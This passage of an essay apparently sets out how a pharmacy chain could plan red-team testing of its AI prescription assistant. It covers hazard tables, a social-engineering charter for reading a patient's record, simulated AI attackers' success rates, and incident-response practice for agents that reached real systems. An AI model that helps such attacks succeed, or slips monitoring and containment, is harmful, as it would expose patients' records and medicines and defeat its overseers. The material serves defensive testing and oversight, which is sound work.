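Much of NIST's recent work is on related subjects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The pharmacy's testers could use this to write a threat model, but not to work out which hazards matter to patients. NIST (2026) is accepting comments on the document, which is a draft, until 18 December. NIST also invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about benchmarks (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*).

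Government AI institutes also cooperate on testing. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, a network with ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, has published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations.

Testers also have to keep the exercise itself safe, because models can reach real systems, as some did in 2026. In October 2026, the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and checking that the containment works before restarting.

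Of the guidance that testers can use now, OWASP's is the most relevant to the pharmacy because it deals with coverage.

Standards can also go out of date. Ee and colleagues warned that rigid methods of evaluating models may quickly become obsolete, and advised NIST to specify the outcomes to evaluate rather than the techniques. A standard for pharmacies might therefore require evidence that strangers can't read a patient's record, but let testers choose the jailbreaks, since the hazard will remain after today's jailbreaks stop working.

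### A hazard-led plan for the pharmacy

The pharmacy's analysts don't have to wait for the standards. For each hazard on their list, they can write down what to test, how to measure coverage, when to stop, and who decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The table shows the completed plan for two hazards, with invented results. Only one of the hazards involves an attacker.

| | Patient receives a drug or strength not currently prescribed (H1) | Someone else reads a patient's record (H5) |
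|---|---|---|
| Test charter | Change a prescription after the nightly copy, then ask the assistant for a repeat | Play the former partner, with an ordinary account and the patient's name and date of birth |
| Coverage measure | 60 conditions: 10 drug groups × 3 changes (cancelled, replaced, new strength) × live record connected or disconnected | 5 routes to the record, including the chat and the password-reset page |
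| Stopping rule | 300 runs, 5 wordings for each condition, without a wrong order; start again after a fix | 150 evenings, 30 on each route, without a success; start again after a fix |
| Result | First round: 50 wrong orders, all after a change of strength. After a fix: none in 300 | No success in 150 evenings |
| Residual risk | About two orders a year for drugs cancelled between the check and the order; errors in the live record not estimated | Success on up to 2% of evenings, for this attacker and this mix of routes |
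| Who decides | Chief pharmacist | Chief executive |

The 50 wrong orders in the first round came from every drug group and every wording, but only when the prescribed strength had changed and the live record was connected. Engineers used this pattern to trace the fault directly to the ordering system, which compared the drug's name but not its strength. A tester without a plan might have seen one of these failures and blamed the model.

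Weidinger and colleagues got a similar benefit from telling testers to target groups defined by both race and gender. No race or gender on its own made the model significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes, but the model produced more stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers who had looked at race and gender separately would have missed this.

Under H5, the 2 per cent limit applies to an attacker who divides the evenings between the five routes as the testers did. The testers spent only 30 evenings on each route, so for an attacker who always uses the weakest one, they can rule out only a success rate above about 10 per cent. The chief executive needs both figures because, if 500 former partners each tried for one evening a year, the first limit would allow up to 10 successes and the second up to 50.

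For hazards such as bad advice, the plan also has to specify who judges the replies. Weidinger and colleagues had two people rate each conversation on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read the explanations and gave another rating. The pharmacy could use the same procedure with three pharmacists. In the study, the choice of judges affected the results. People from the group under attack thought the model had broken the rule on hate speech in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for other people.

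*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, turns red-team results into a safety case for one deployment. The case contains the hazard, the claims, the evidence, "defeaters" that would undermine the claims, and what to monitor afterwards. Developers set limits on failures in advance and repeat the procedure after any change to the model, the prompt, the resources or the agents' rules. The pharmacy should add defeaters to its plan. For H5, one would be a new jailbreak posted online.

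### Room for surprises

A plan based on known hazards directs testers to areas the analysts have already examined. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest giving them the instructions as a starting point. The chain can also reserve part of its budget for testers who have no instructions.

Ten specialists working for two weeks provide 800 hours. Two rounds of tests for H1 take 100 hours, at ten minutes a run, and the 150 evenings for H5 take 300 hours, at two hours each. If the chain reserves 160 hours, a fifth of the total, for unguided exploration, it has 240 left for the other three hazards. The fifth is a guess, and the chain should increase it if the explorers keep finding hazards that aren't on the list.

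Suppose one explorer tells the assistant that she left her sleeping tablets on a train, and the assistant orders another month's supply. She repeats the story on each of the next four days and has five months' worth of sedatives by the end of the week. Her doctor has authorised six repeats, so every order matches a current prescription and passes the check against the live record.

The five hazards on the list don't include this one, because H1 is about drugs and strengths that no prescription covers. The analysts therefore add a new hazard and work through it as they did the others:

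- **Hazard (H6):** A patient has more of a medicine at home than is safe (L1, L3).
- **Unsafe control action:** The assistant places an order before the next supply is due.
- **Scenario:** The ordering system checks whether the prescription is current, but not when the patient last received the drug.
- **Requirement:** The ordering system must send early requests to a pharmacist.
- **Test charter:** Ask for early supplies of drugs from all ten groups, with a different excuse each time.

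The analysts then check the new requirement against the older hazards. A patient who really has lost her epilepsy tablets must now wait for a pharmacist and might run out (H2), so they set a time limit for answering early requests.

Developers' published policies don't always provide for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework 10 per cent for how it uses red-teaming findings, because the framework allowed only for risks the company had already specified. The review recommends that developers do open-ended red-teaming and repeat their risk modelling whenever testers discover a new risk, including in other areas the discovery affects.

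### Evidence on structured and unstructured testing

No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned human red-teamers to structured or unstructured work on the same system and compared the hazards they found. Weidinger and colleagues' comparison wasn't an experiment. The closest thing to such an experiment is a 2026 simulation by Feffer and colleagues, in which the testers were AI models.

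The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded at each level of detail in the instructions, averaged over five target models:

| Kind of harm | Named only in general | Narrower category | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More precise instructions led to fewer successful attacks for two kinds of harm, but for psychological harm the most precise instructions led to the most. Attacks succeeded 18.0 per cent of the time with short instructions, 14.9 per cent with medium ones and 19.2 per cent with long ones. Feffer and colleagues think medium-length instructions may restrict the attacker without giving it enough help, though they did not assign lengths at random. The main patterns held when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target.

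These results are a reason to try several versions of a charter, but success rates don't show whether structure makes testers miss hazards like H6. The researchers also say that simulations can't replace research with people.

A more direct experiment would be fairly inexpensive. The organisers could plant ten faults in a copy of the pharmacy's assistant, five related to listed hazards and five unrelated to them. They would randomly assign half the testers to follow charters and let the rest test freely. If the first group found more of the faults related to listed hazards and the second found more of the others, the chain would have good reason to divide its budget between chartered and free testing.

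### Small teams

A start-up with five employees can't spend 800 hours on testing, but a hazard-led plan mainly changes how a team uses the hours it has. The extra time goes to the analysis, and Rismani's illustrative analyses of image generators took 10 to 12 hours each. Even an analysis that took ten times as long would use at most 15 per cent of the chain's 800 hours.

AI models can do some of this work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used one model to propose scenarios for each unsafe control action and another to group the scenarios. It warns that this can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage.

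The tools also add hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and identified several, such as a report emailed with unresolved errors, or a tampered system description that misdirects the analysis. A small team could still use a model to draft its table of unsafe actions, as long as a pharmacist then removes the nonsense and adds what is missing.

Repeating the tests may cost more than the analysis. If the supplier updates its model four times a year and testers play the former partner for 150 evenings after each update, the tests will take 1,200 hours a year. Safeguards outside the model are cheaper to retest. The ordering system applies the same check whichever model sends the order, so after an update the chain might test only one wording for each of the 60 conditions, which takes ten hours. A small company therefore has a financial reason, as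 well as a safety reason, to put its most important safeguards in ordinary software.

### Who can stop a launch

Even a good plan achieves little if the company launches regardless of the result. Internal testers may be unwilling to block a release, and outside testers may be unable to, so Feffer and colleagues suggest mixed teams, but only if someone is also required to disclose what the team recommended and what the company did about it. Ee and colleagues would give outside testers authority over their methods and scope, along with enough access, time and money. They would also like a separate body, such as an audit oversight board, to hold those testers to account.

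The chain's plan can also block the assistant's launch by default until every hazard has a passing result and a signature from the person named in the last row. Testers don't have to argue for a delay, and a manager who wants to launch anyway has to ask for an exception in writing. The chief pharmacist shouldn't report to the head of the app project, who may earn a bonus for launching on time.

She still works for the chain, though, and the board could replace her or approve a weaker stopping rule before testing begins. The plan can't prevent that, but it leaves a record that an inspector or an injured patient's lawyer could use to find out who accepted the risk and what they knew at the time.
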